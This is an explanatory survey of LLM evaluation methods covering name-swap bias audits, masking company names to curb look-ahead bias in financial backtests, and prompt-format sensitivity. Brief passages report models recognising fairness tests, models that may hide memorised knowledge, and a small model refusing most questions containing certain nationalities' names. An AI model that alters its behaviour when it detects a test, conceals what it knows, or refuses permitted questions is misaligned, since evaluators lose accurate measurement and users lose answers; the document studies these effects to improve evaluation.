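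*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) compares names from seven nationalities with the letters X and Y in questions about what is likely or possible. For 23 of the 29 models, accuracy with any nationality's names differed from accuracy with the letters by at most 4.7 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 13 to 34 points lower with names, mainly because it often refused to answer. It refused 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy ranged only from 51% to 57%. Averaging over randomly drawn names would have hidden the differences in refusal rate between nationalities.

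### When the name is the treatment

Audits of racial or gender bias measure the effect of the name, using a method that comes from experiments with employers. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent out identical résumés under different names. Résumés with the names "Emily" or "Greg" received 50% more callbacks than those with "Lakisha" or "Jamal". An evaluator who drew such names at random and pooled all the answers would miss the difference. The evaluator has to record the names, compare the groups, and balance how often each name appears on each application and at each position in a list.

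Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, asked GPT-4 for advice about people with 40 names, such as how much to offer someone for a used car. They left out "Denzel Washington" because the model might have responded to the actor. They put each name into 42 prompts and repeated each prompt 100 times, giving 168,000 answers. Names associated with Black women led to the least favourable outcomes. The differences largely disappeared in most scenarios when the prompt included a relevant number, such as the car's estimated value. A name, like a bias towards a letter, seems to matter most when little else in the prompt determines the answer.

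More recent audits have found much smaller effects. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated, approved or ranked job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked candidates, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of race was 0.049, but the difference between the two was within the margin of error. The tasks differ from those of Salinas and colleagues, so the smaller effects don't prove that newer models are less biased.

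This audit also found a problem with swapping names between identical texts. When the models ranked four copies of one application under four names and were allowed to declare ties, they declared a tie every time. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were avoiding the subject of race. Most models also identified such prompts as tests of fairness. Khan and colleagues forced models to choose, but Vohra and Ravikiran argue that position would then be the only systematic influence on the answer. This isn't always true, since the models Khan and colleagues tested favoured particular sources even after the researchers controlled for order.

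To avoid ties, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the model four applications of different quality and rotated the names through them. Across all prompts, each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position.

Without such balancing, chance can produce a difference that looks convincingly like bias. In a side experiment with reworded instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. But chance had given them weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 with the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the other group. When the researchers compared the same applications, the new wording changed the racial difference by only −0.01.

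### Why each group needs many names

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) asked models to rate patients' pain from 0 to 10. Their first study used two names for each combination of race and sex, and compared every group with white men. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated the other groups 0.133 points higher on average than "Greg Baker", but only 0.010 points higher than "Todd Walsh". An evaluator who used only "Greg Baker" might have concluded that the model underestimated white men's pain.

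Suppose the average ratings for different names in the same group vary with a standard deviation of *s*. With *m* names in each of two groups, the error that this variation adds to the difference between the groups is about

s × √(2/m)

If *s* is 0.1 points, the error is 0.14 points with one name per group, 0.10 with two and 0.02 with 50.

In a second study, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models and repeated identical prompts with new random seeds as a baseline. Changing the patient's identity changed the answer more often than changing the seed did, but only by a median of 0.5 percentage points. None of the study's 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. Their evidence is stronger for pain ratings than for prescriptions, because the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended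 strong opioids.

### What else a name signals

As with arbitrary labels, using more names doesn't average out a trait that most of them share. If the names chosen for Black applicants also suggest lower social class, the audit measures the effects of race and class together. Butler and Homola, in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, defend the assumption that people react only to the race such names suggest. But *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports the opposing finding from five surveys.

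Age is another such trait. Johfre tested how people perceive 228 American names and found that most strongly signal an age. People were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black. The ages people guessed also corresponded poorly to the average birth years of people with those names, so evaluators cannot rely on birth records to match names by perceived age. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and of 26 other characteristics for 336 of them. Evaluators can use these ratings to choose names that differ in perceived race but are similar in other respects.

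Another option is to estimate the effects separately. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked five small models which of two first names fitted a sentence better, and collected 300,000 answers. Their statistical model splits *e* into terms for gender, age, popularity and race, and adds one for position. Position had the largest effect, with the models' odds of choosing the name listed first between 2.5 and 22 to 1. Gender came next, followed by age, popularity and race.

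Four of the five models preferred names popular in the 1980s to names popular in the 2010s. Some of this preference is probably correct reasoning. One sentence was about a 45th birthday and another about a 20th high school reunion, and someone with a name typical of the 2010s is unlikely to be old enough for either. To measure bias, an evaluator has to use sentences in which age gives no reason to prefer either name.

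A name may also fail to signal the intended group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put first names into requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They used three lists of names, taking 50 from each list for every combination of race and gender. When they asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race and allowed it to answer "unknown", it identified users with typically Black names as Black in only 9% to 36% of cases, depending on the list. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, it did so in 99%. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-Plus inferred voters' ethnicity correctly about 75% of the time. A model may therefore be able to infer ethnicity from a name but not do so when it gives advice. An audit that finds no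 difference between names doesn't show how the model would treat someone whose race is stated in the prompt.

The three lists had few names in common, but the changes they caused in the models' answers correlated at about 0.99. The changes caused by Black and white names also correlated at about 0.99, so most of the agreement between lists probably came from adding any name to the prompt, not from the race it suggested. The agreement is therefore not strong evidence that the choice of list doesn't matter.

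Tonneau and colleagues signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of these signals led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. They recommend using several kinds of signal and reporting the result for each separately.

The result may also depend on the task. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) tried to remove racial bias from Llama 3 8B by switching off the parts of the network that contributed to it. The average bias fell almost to zero when they tested the model on the same type of decision they had used to identify those parts, but by only about 40% when they identified the parts from financial decisions and tested the model on purchases. An evaluator who finds little bias in loan decisions therefore still has to test purchases.

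## What masking real names removes and what it leaves

Most company news fits only one company, so evaluators can rarely swap the names in two stories. Researchers who want to keep a model's brand preferences from affecting how it judges such news therefore usually mask the name instead. They have tested masking most thoroughly in finance, where they can compare a model's predictions with later share prices or credit ratings.

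### Look-ahead bias

A *backtest* applies a forecasting method to old data to see how well it would have worked. If the method is a language model, its training data may contain the outcome. A model trained in 2024 and given a news story from 2019 may predict the company's next year from memory, even though the story contains nothing about that year. Researchers call this *look-ahead bias*.

A brand preference moves a model's answers in the same direction whether or not the preference is justified, whereas a memory of what happened moves them towards the correct answer. This look-ahead bias raises the model's score in a backtest but gives no advantage in predicting events that have not happened yet.

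Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much GPT-4o had memorised by giving it a date and asking for the US unemployment rate. GPT-4o's average error was 0.03 percentage points for months before October 2023, when its training data ended, compared with 0.26 for later months.

Instructing the model to ignore what it had memorised did not reliably help. Lopez-Lira and colleagues began the conversation with an instruction to use no knowledge from after 2010, then asked about economic growth in later quarters. GPT-4o correctly said whether growth was above 2.5% in 98% of the quarters it answered, compared with 40% for quarters after its real cutoff. When the question itself repeated the instruction, the model refused to answer for 38 of 51 quarters and answered correctly for 69% of the other 13. The lower score doesn't show that it was forecasting without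 its memory, because a model can have memorised an answer and still not give it.

Look-ahead bias can affect tasks that don't look like forecasts. A model that knows about the 2008 financial crisis may describe an optimistic 2007 article about housing as negative. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. That knowledge would not change a count of the words in a report, but it would change a list of the report's "risks", because hindsight affects which concerns seem important.

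A company's name can also make predictions worse. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) distinguishes look-ahead bias from a *distraction effect*, in which general knowledge of a company interferes with how the model reads a headline. When Glasserman and Lin removed company names from headlines, predictions improved for the period covered by the training data. Distraction therefore seems to have mattered more than look-ahead bias in their data, and a change in score after masking can reflect both effects.

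### Two ways to mask a text

*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main methods on transcripts of earnings calls, where a company's managers discuss its results with investors.

The simpler method uses placeholders. A small program replaces every name, date and number in the text with a label that combines its type and a number assigned in order of appearance, so "Apple" becomes "ORG_1" and "Tim Cook" becomes "PERSON_1" throughout. Names, dates and numbers made up about 19% of the text in an average transcript.

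The other method, which Engelberg and colleagues call *entity neutering*, uses a language model to mask the text repeatedly:

1. The model replaces names and other identifying details with placeholders.
2. A separate model tries to identify the company and the date. If it identifies neither, the masked text is finished.
3. Otherwise, the first model paraphrases the text to remove recognisable expressions. For example, "SEC", the American financial regulator, may become "the regulatory body".
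4. The separate model tries again. If it succeeds, a new round begins with stricter instructions.

In the version that Wu and colleagues used, the process stops after three rounds, even if the separate model can still identify the company.

A seminar abstract published by the Universidad de Chile describes how Engelberg and colleagues tested the method on more than 500,000 financial news articles. After masking, language models identified the company no more often than they would have by chance. Among the articles they could not identify, the original and masked versions had the same sentiment more than 90% of the time.

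Longer texts are harder to mask. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini could name the company in 66.9% of earnings calls masked with placeholders and 9.0% of those masked repeatedly. The 9.0% figure may be too low, because the repeated masking had rewritten the texts to pass a very similar test. A stronger model may also notice clues that the testing model missed.

### How models recognise a masked company

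Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in an opening statement by the chief executive of Ethan Allen, an American furniture company. GPT-4o still identified the company and the quarter, the first of 2018. The remaining text mentioned design centres, a retail division and wholesale backlogs. Few companies have all three, though the researchers describe the language as generic.

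They repeated this test on earnings calls from 2006 to 2023, using Engelberg and colleagues' masking approach. The table shows how often GPT-4o was right, in percent.

| Companies | Company | Year | Quarter and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 100 | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 61.6 | 1.4 |
| Amazon | 85.3 | 30.7 | 4.0 |
| Large companies | 65.8 | 44.7 | 8.1 |
| Medium companies | 40.8 | 39.9 | 7.3 |
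| Small companies | 30.9 | 33.3 | 5.8 |

These rates are much higher than the 9.0% that Wu and colleagues measured after repeated masking. GPT-4o is larger than GPT-4o-mini and may have seen these calls in training, whereas Wu and colleagues used calls from after the training cutoff.

GPT-4o rarely identified the exact quarter, except for Apple. A model needs both the company and the date to recall how a share price reacted to a particular call. But the company alone may bias a forecast, since a model that recognises Amazon has also learned that Amazon grew enormously over those years.

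Masked names are harder to identify from short texts. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked single headlines about the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5% of the time. This is five times the rate expected from guessing at random among the 71 companies, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%. Whether the result is evidence of recognition therefore depends on which of these baselines is used.

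The same problem affects another of their results. They had GPT-4o summarise each headline as a sentence about its likely effect on the company, masked that sentence and asked the model to name the company's industry. It was right for 62.4% of the headlines about consumer companies, compared with 20% for random guessing among five industries, but for only 5.9% of those about health companies. A model that answered "consumer" whenever it was unsure would show the same pattern. If its answers had not depended on the text, the five rates would have added up to 100%. They added up to 122%, so the model did recognise some industries, but much less often than a reader would conclude from the 62.4% alone.

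### The matched-distractor test

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) designed a recognition test with a more careful baseline. The test is part of OLIVIA, their procedure for testing whether language models can predict share prices from news. Most of the models they tested were *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

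They replaced company names with "the company" and people's names with "an executive" or "a person". They also removed dates and price movements but kept figures such as revenue and earnings per share, because these were often the news itself. The masking missed a name or date in fewer than 0.5% of the texts.

Each model then received 400 masked texts and, for each one, had to choose the right company from four in the same sector and of similar size. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, but a model can do better without reading the text by always picking the company that is in the news most. The right company must have been in the news that day, whereas a randomly chosen wrong answer, or *distractor*, may rarely be in the news at all. With random distractors, this strategy scored 36%.

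Dehkordi and colleagues therefore chose distractors that were in the news about as often as the right company. This reduced the same strategy's score to 28%, which they used as the baseline. The commercial decision models scored between 62% and 74%. Laya, an open-weight model, scored 32%, which is within the margin of error of the baseline.

Corrected for lucky guesses, as in a multiple-choice test, a score of 74% means the model recognised the company in about (0.74 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28) = 64% of cases. A score of 62% corresponds to about 47%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for earnings calls, because choosing from four companies is easier than naming one without options.

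The models presumably recognised the companies from the news itself, since a detail such as a drug approval or a number of stores can be enough to identify a company. Renaming the variables in a mathematical problem has the same weakness, because the problem's structure does not change.

### Recognition and memory

A model can identify a company without having memorised what its shares did next. In one of Lopez-Lira and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o received all of a company's masked headlines from one month. It named the company in 21.1% of cases from before its training cutoff and 28.6% of cases from after it. The second group had only 133 cases, but the model could not have memorised those headlines, so it must have identified the companies using information about them in its training data.

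Dehkordi and colleagues looked for signs that recognising companies had improved their models' predictions. They measured accuracy by the correlation between each day's predicted and actual rankings of share price movements, averaged over all days. For d1-ultra, the model that recognised the most companies, the average correlation was 0.026 with masked texts and 0.029 with the names restored.

This small difference is weak evidence that memory did not affect the results. If d1-ultra recognised most of the companies in the masked texts, restoring their names gave it little new information, and both results could contain the same bias.

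Laya provides better evidence, because it barely recognised the companies. Its predictions correlated with price movements between one day's close and the next day's opening (0.037) but not with movements after the opening (−0.017). The commercial models showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.074 to 0.077 before the opening and about zero after it. Recognition is therefore not needed for this pattern, although it could explain why the commercial models' correlations were higher.

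If a model fails to identify the company in a masked text, that doesn't prove the text is safe to use. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that the model might have identified the company if asked a different question, and that a model may use its memory without identifying the company. For example, a masked text about falling demand for flights and hotels could lead a model to use what it learned about 2020, whichever airline the text described.

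Removing such clues also makes the text less useful. A headline about a smartphone maker with weak demand in China in late 2018 points to Apple. If the evaluator shortens it to "a company reported weak demand", the model can no longer identify Apple, but it also has much less to base a forecast on.

### Information lost through masking

Wu and colleagues illustrate this loss with a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. If the company is a retailer close to bankruptcy, the layoffs suggest that its problems are getting worse. If it is a profitable technology company, they may reflect careful cost control. With the name and number masked, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees", so the model can't distinguish them. The company's name helps the model interpret the announcement, just as a descriptive column heading helps it interpret a table of data.

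Wu and colleagues measured the loss from masking on 2,488 earnings calls from after October 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data ended, to keep the model's memory from affecting the results. They asked the model to score how likely S&P was to lower each company's credit rating within a year. When the model read the original text, a score one standard deviation higher went with a 6.1-point higher chance of an actual downgrade. The difference was 4.7 points with placeholders and 4.9 with repeated masking.

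Their explanation starts from two scores for the same call, *R* from the original text and *A* from the masked text. Both are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If ρ is the correlation between them, then

A = ρR + u

where *u* is the part of the masked score that is unrelated to the original score. Suppose the outcome *Y* depends on the original score, and the masked score adds nothing useful to it:

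Y = μ + βR + ε

An evaluator who has only the masked score will then measure a slope of

b_A = Cov(Y, A) / Var(A) = ρβ

If β is 6 points and ρ is 0.9, the masked score has a slope of 5.4 points. The share of variation in outcomes it explains is multiplied by ρ², so a score that explained 10% before masking would explain 8.1% after.

In the downgrade test, ρ was about 0.90, so this simple formula predicts a slope of 5.5 points. The measured slopes were 4.7 and 4.9, each with a margin of error of about 2 points. The regressions also adjusted for each company's finances, which the formula leaves out.

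The formula assumes that masked scores add nothing to the original ones. Wu and colleagues tested this by putting original and masked scores into one regression. The original score still predicted downgrades, but neither masked score contributed detectably.

Masking weakened the result less when Wu and colleagues had the model rate the tone of a call and compared the rating with the share price's reaction. The slope fell by only about 6%, and the masked scores added some information to the original ones. The names may have distracted the model slightly, or two imperfect ratings of a call may be more informative than one.

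Kim and Lim (2026), in *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions*, found that masking company names did not reduce accuracy in one task. A model read 41,640 analyst reports and scored each analyst's opinion on ten questions, such as whether earnings would grow. The researchers used these scores to tell reports that raised the analyst's price target from reports that lowered it. Given one report of each kind, the scores ranked the pair correctly 86.0% of the time, with or without the company's name. The masking removed only the name and the stock market symbol, and the reports stated the analysts' opinions directly, so scoring them required little knowledge of which company they described.

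### Evidence removed and evidence read differently

To find out which details mattered, Wu and colleagues masked the calls again but left one type of detail in place each time.

| Details left in the text | Increase in downgrade risk per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| All (original text) | 6.1 points |
| Numbers and dates | 5.8 points |
| Companies and people | 5.8 points |
| Other names, such as products | 5.1 points |
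| Places | 4.9 points |
| None (placeholders only) | 4.7 points |

Keeping the numbers recovered most of the loss even with the names masked. An evaluator could therefore mask the names but keep figures such as revenue and earnings per share, as Dehkordi and colleagues did. However, exact figures may also help a model recognise the company.

Wu and colleagues then examined how masking changed the model's reasoning. They asked it to rate each call on ten factors that S&P uses, such as how easily the company can pay its short-term debts, and to support each rating with an exact quotation. Masking reduced the number of supported ratings by only about 4%, but the model often chose different quotations. For the company's competitive position, only 34% of the quotations stayed the same after masking with placeholders.

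Masking could change which passage the model quoted as evidence, and it could also change the rating when the model quoted the same passage. Wu and colleagues separated these two effects by constructing four versions of the ratings: the original, the original with only the change of evidence, the original with only the change of interpretation, and the fully masked version. They compared how much of the variation in downgrades each version explained.

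Suppose the original ratings explain 10.0%, changing the evidence alone reduces this to 9.2%, changing the interpretation alone reduces it to 8.9%, and changing both reduces it to 8.0%. Changing the evidence lowers the figure by 0.8 points if it comes first (10.0 − 9.2) and by 0.9 if it comes second (8.9 − 8.0), for an average of 0.85. The same calculation for the interpretation gives 1.15. The two averages add up to the total loss of 2.0 points, so the evidence accounts for about 43% of it. This method is called a *Shapley decomposition*.

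In the real data, about 41% of the loss came from different evidence and about 59% from different readings of the same evidence. The shares were almost identical for both masking methods. This split assumes that the ratings were based on the quotations, which is uncertain because a model can select a quotation to fit a rating it has already produced.

The model also rated risk three to four percentage points higher on several factors, such as debt and cash flow, when placeholders replaced the company names. If an evaluator compared masked companies with named ones, the masked ones would therefore look riskier.

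### What a gap between named and masked results can mean

A model may score lower on masked text because it can no longer use memorised outcomes, or because masking removed useful information. Comparing masked and unmasked scores can't show which. The evaluator also needs scores on events after the training cutoff, whose outcomes were not in the training data. The following accuracies are invented.

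| Text | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Named | 64% | 58% |
| Masked | 59% | 55% |
| Gap | 5 points | 3 points |

After the cutoff, the model can't rely on memory, so the 3-point gap between the named and masked scores is the loss from missing information minus any gain from removing distraction. If that net loss is the same before the cutoff, removing memory accounts for only 2 of the 5 points there. The named score falls by 6 points at the cutoff, which is the full look-ahead bias. The masked score still falls by 4, so masking left most of the bias in place.

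In the example, the gap between named and masked results is 5 points, smaller than the actual bias of 6, because the model still recognises many of the companies. An evaluator with only the first column might conclude that masking had removed 5 points of bias. Engelberg and colleagues treat the gap as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. This is reasonable if masking removes all effects of the model's memory, and they applied it to articles that their models could not identify.

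Wu and colleagues used a similar comparison to test for look-ahead bias in their downgrade scores:

outcome = d₀ + d₁ × score + d₂ × before + d₃ × (score × before) + error

"Before" is 1 for calls from before the cutoff and 0 for later ones. If the model has memorised outcomes, its scores should predict them better for calls before the cutoff, making d₃ positive. For the original text, the estimate of d₃ was −0.5 percentage points, compared with a slope of 6.1 after the cutoff, so there was no sign of look-ahead bias. But the margin of error is about 3 points, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed.

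The test could also include downgrades that the model could not have learned about. If a company held its call in September 2023, S&P had nearly a year after the cutoff to lower its rating. Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with downgrades within three months, and again found no sign of bias.

The comparison works only if the task is equally hard before and after the cutoff. In Wu and colleagues' test with share prices, d₃ was clearly negative, meaning the scores predicted better after the cutoff. Memory can't explain this, so the relation between the tone of a call and the share price had probably changed. Wu and colleagues treat this test as uninformative.

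Small samples are another difficulty. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had GPT-4o predict whether Google's shares would rise or fall on days with news about the company. It was right 57% of the time before the cutoff and 74% after it, but the 74% comes from only 27 predictions, so its margin of error is about 17 points. An evaluator would need more than 500 independent predictions from after the cutoff to reliably detect a 6-point fall in accuracy, and predictions for different companies on the same day are not fully independent.

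### Alternatives to masking

Researchers can avoid look-ahead bias by training a separate model for each period on only earlier text. Prompts can then keep real names and lose no information. But training a leading model from scratch for every test date would be far too expensive, so researchers have to use smaller ones. Using an existing model whose training ended before the test period is cheaper, but such models are older and often weaker, and the evaluator has to trust the developer's stated cutoff.

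Other methods try to suppress a model's memory while it generates an answer. Merchant and Levy, in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, adjust a large model's token scores with two small models, one trained on the information to be forgotten and the other on the information to be kept. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, search for a prompt that brings out a model's memory of past outcomes, then use that prompt to reduce the memory's influence on the answer. The strength of this correction depends on the company and date.

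Both methods avoid retraining the large model, but they need access to its token scores, which many companies don't provide. It is also hard to verify that the methods work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that an observer who sees only a model's answers can't tell whether training has made it forget something or only hide it, and a similar doubt applies to these methods.

A *forward test* uses news published after the model's release, so the outcomes can't have been in its training data. It takes time, and developers may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Dehkordi and colleagues could not avoid this delay because their data ended in July, before their commercial models came out in October 2026. When they published, they had registered a forward test of at least three months but had not yet run it.

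Because the new period may be harder to predict, they will also measure how much each commercial model's accuracy changes between the old and new periods, and subtract the change for simpler methods that have no memory of the outcomes. If the commercial models lose more accuracy than the simpler methods, memory probably contributed to the commercial models' earlier results.

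## Sensitivity to wording and format that shuffled names do not touch

An evaluator who shuffles the names of two bus plans still has to choose the rest of the prompt. They may put a colon or a dash after "Plan A", list the plans on one line or two, and ask for a single letter or a full sentence. If these choices stay the same in every trial, shuffling the names can't cancel their effect on the answer.

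### A spread of 76 points

The best-known measurement of such effects is by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote rules that generate prompt formats with the same meaning. The rules start from a format such as "Passage: … Answer: …" and keep the words the same, but change the punctuation after each heading, the spaces and line breaks, the letter case of the headings and the style of any list labels.

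They used 53 tasks, 19 of them multiple-choice and 34 text classification. For each task, they drew ten formats at random and kept the few-shot examples and their order fixed. The *spread* is the model's accuracy with the best format minus its accuracy with the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest they highlight, 76 points, came from LLaMA-2-13B, an open model Meta released in 2023.

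The 76-point spread is therefore the worst case among many tasks. A spread also tends to grow as an evaluator tries more formats, because each new one may be the best or worst so far. When Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats instead of ten, the larger LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points, and GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56. Spreads from studies that used different numbers of formats are not directly comparable.

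Some of the individual changes were tiny.

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| No colon after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| A space added after each heading's double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Sentences labelled A and B instead of I and II | 36.0% | 61.4% |
| Headings in lower case instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

For these figures, the researchers compared the probabilities of the valid answers, so badly formed replies can't explain the low scores. The colons changed which answer the model gave the highest probability.

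A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least 2 points in a different format. Using the same format for every model therefore doesn't make a comparison fair, and neither does using the same few-shot examples, for the same reason.

### Newer and larger models

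Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, tested newer models with a similar set of formats. On ten tasks, the average spread was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 3.2 for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3. On some tasks, the two larger models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues extended such tests to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Brittlebench* (2026). They altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests in four ways: with typos and misplaced spaces, with extra characters at the start or end, with added text such as a persona for the model, and with paraphrases. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

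| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra characters | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The larger models did much better than Llama 3.1 8B with extra characters, but not much better with typos. Typos differ from a new separator because they make the text harder for anyone to read. The losses are somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers ran each prompt once and reported the worst result in each group, which may be worst partly by chance.

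Romanou and colleagues report that a single alteration changed the models' ranking in 63% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how far the scores moved, because two models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a very small change in score.

Spaces and line breaks at the end of a prompt can greatly change a model's score. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) tested a code-writing model with 7 billion parameters on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 34% across nine different endings to the same prompts, and two endings with line breaks reduced it to almost zero. The likely cause is the tokenizer, which often joins a line break to the spaces after it. A prompt that ends in a line break therefore makes the model continue from a point where its training texts rarely had a boundary between tokens.

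With very long prompts, format can have large effects on current models too. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) invented a fictional universe of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures, each with a unique made-up name, so the models could not have learned anything about them in training. He presented the same facts as a list with headings, as plain lines, as prose and as tables, and asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to recall some of them.

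Recall was nearly perfect in every format up to roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, then fell by different amounts in different formats. At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy varied by 48 points between its best and worst formats. No format was best for all models, and the best format for one model at one length could be the worst for another. Models near their context limits also began refusing to answer, in up to 90% of cases, so a low score there doesn't necessarily mean the model confused the facts.

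In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow in one reply, such as words to include or avoid. He put the rules either in the *system prompt*, where a developer sets general instructions, or in the user's message. With 160 rules, placement mattered at least as much as format for four of the five models. Using the system prompt helped some models and hurt others, so an evaluator can't pick a neutral placement in advance.

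### Replies that the scoring program can't read

Some of these score changes come from the program that marks the answers. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) tested four open models on seven question sets using five *wrappers*, templates that surround a question and specify the form of the reply. One wrapper asked for the answer alone, and another asked for JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. Mehta asked each model 200 questions from each set five times in each wrapper, for a total of 140,000 replies.

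The index in the title is the difference between a model's accuracy in its best wrapper and its worst, averaged over the seven sets. It was 76 points for Phi-4, 55 for Gemma 2 9B, 22 for Mistral 7B and 2 for Qwen 2.5 72B. The largest model was the most stable, but four models are too few to separate the effect of size from other differences.

Phi-4's results with JSON show how such a large gap can arise. The instructions asked for a JSON object without any markup, but 85% of Phi-4's replies started with the marks that programmers put around a block of code. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, counted all the others as wrong, and recorded an accuracy of 0.7%.

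The recorded accuracy is a product of two rates:

accuracy = (share of replies the program can read) × (share of those that are correct)

Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly. If the scoring program can read 98% of its replies in one wrapper and 3% in another, the model scores about 78% in the first and 2.4% in the second, even though its answers are equally accurate in both. The lower score reflects a failure to follow instructions, which matters to a company whose software needs valid JSON, but it is misleading as a measure of general knowledge.

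Across all combinations of model, wrapper and question set, Mehta found that a 10-point rise in the share of readable replies went with an 8-point rise in accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program marks every unreadable reply as wrong, so the two rates must rise together to some extent. The Phi-4 example is more convincing because it shows what the fault is. Mehta also limited every reply to 24 tokens, which is often too short for the wrapper in which the model had to reason first. Some replies in that wrapper probably ended before the model answered.

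Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, reached a similar conclusion with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. They attribute much of the reported sensitivity to scoring methods that match the reply to the expected text too strictly or compare the probabilities of the possible answers. Seleznyov and colleagues' results support this explanation for strict matching but not for comparing probabilities. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy had a standard deviation across formats of 16 points when they required it to write its answer and matched the text exactly, but 1.5 points when they compared probabilities.

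The example with the missing colons shows that scoring can't explain everything. To find out how much it explains, an evaluator can report the share of unreadable replies for each format and mark a sample of those replies by hand. Some providers also offer a setting that forces valid JSON, which removes this problem when the test isn't about following instructions.

### Questions about beliefs and values

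Unlike factual questions, questions about values have no correct answer to steer a model towards the same choice however they are phrased, so a small change in format may be enough to change that choice. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of question using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The factual questions came from three tests, including MMLU. The values questions came from the Political Compass Test, the World Values Survey and ValueBench, a collection of questionnaires about values.

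The study changed each question in seven ways, ran the model at temperature 0, and measured *consistency*, the share of a question's versions that received the model's most common answer to that question.

| What changed | Factual questions | Questions about beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
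| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

The averages are 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for beliefs. The figures for option order are suspiciously low and pull both averages down. A model that chose the same option in every order for 80% of the factual questions would have a consistency above 0.80. One possible reason is that the researchers compared the letters of the answers after reordering, not the options behind them, which would make a model that followed the content look inconsistent. Without the option-order row, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86. The gap is smaller but remains, and format accounts for the largest part of it.

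The measure also counts a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a complete change of answer. Neighbouring options on a survey may express nearly the same view, unlike those on a factual test, so some of the extra inconsistency on belief questions might not affect a survey's conclusions. Kamal and colleagues recommend that researchers not treat an answer as a model's belief unless it persists when the prompt changes.

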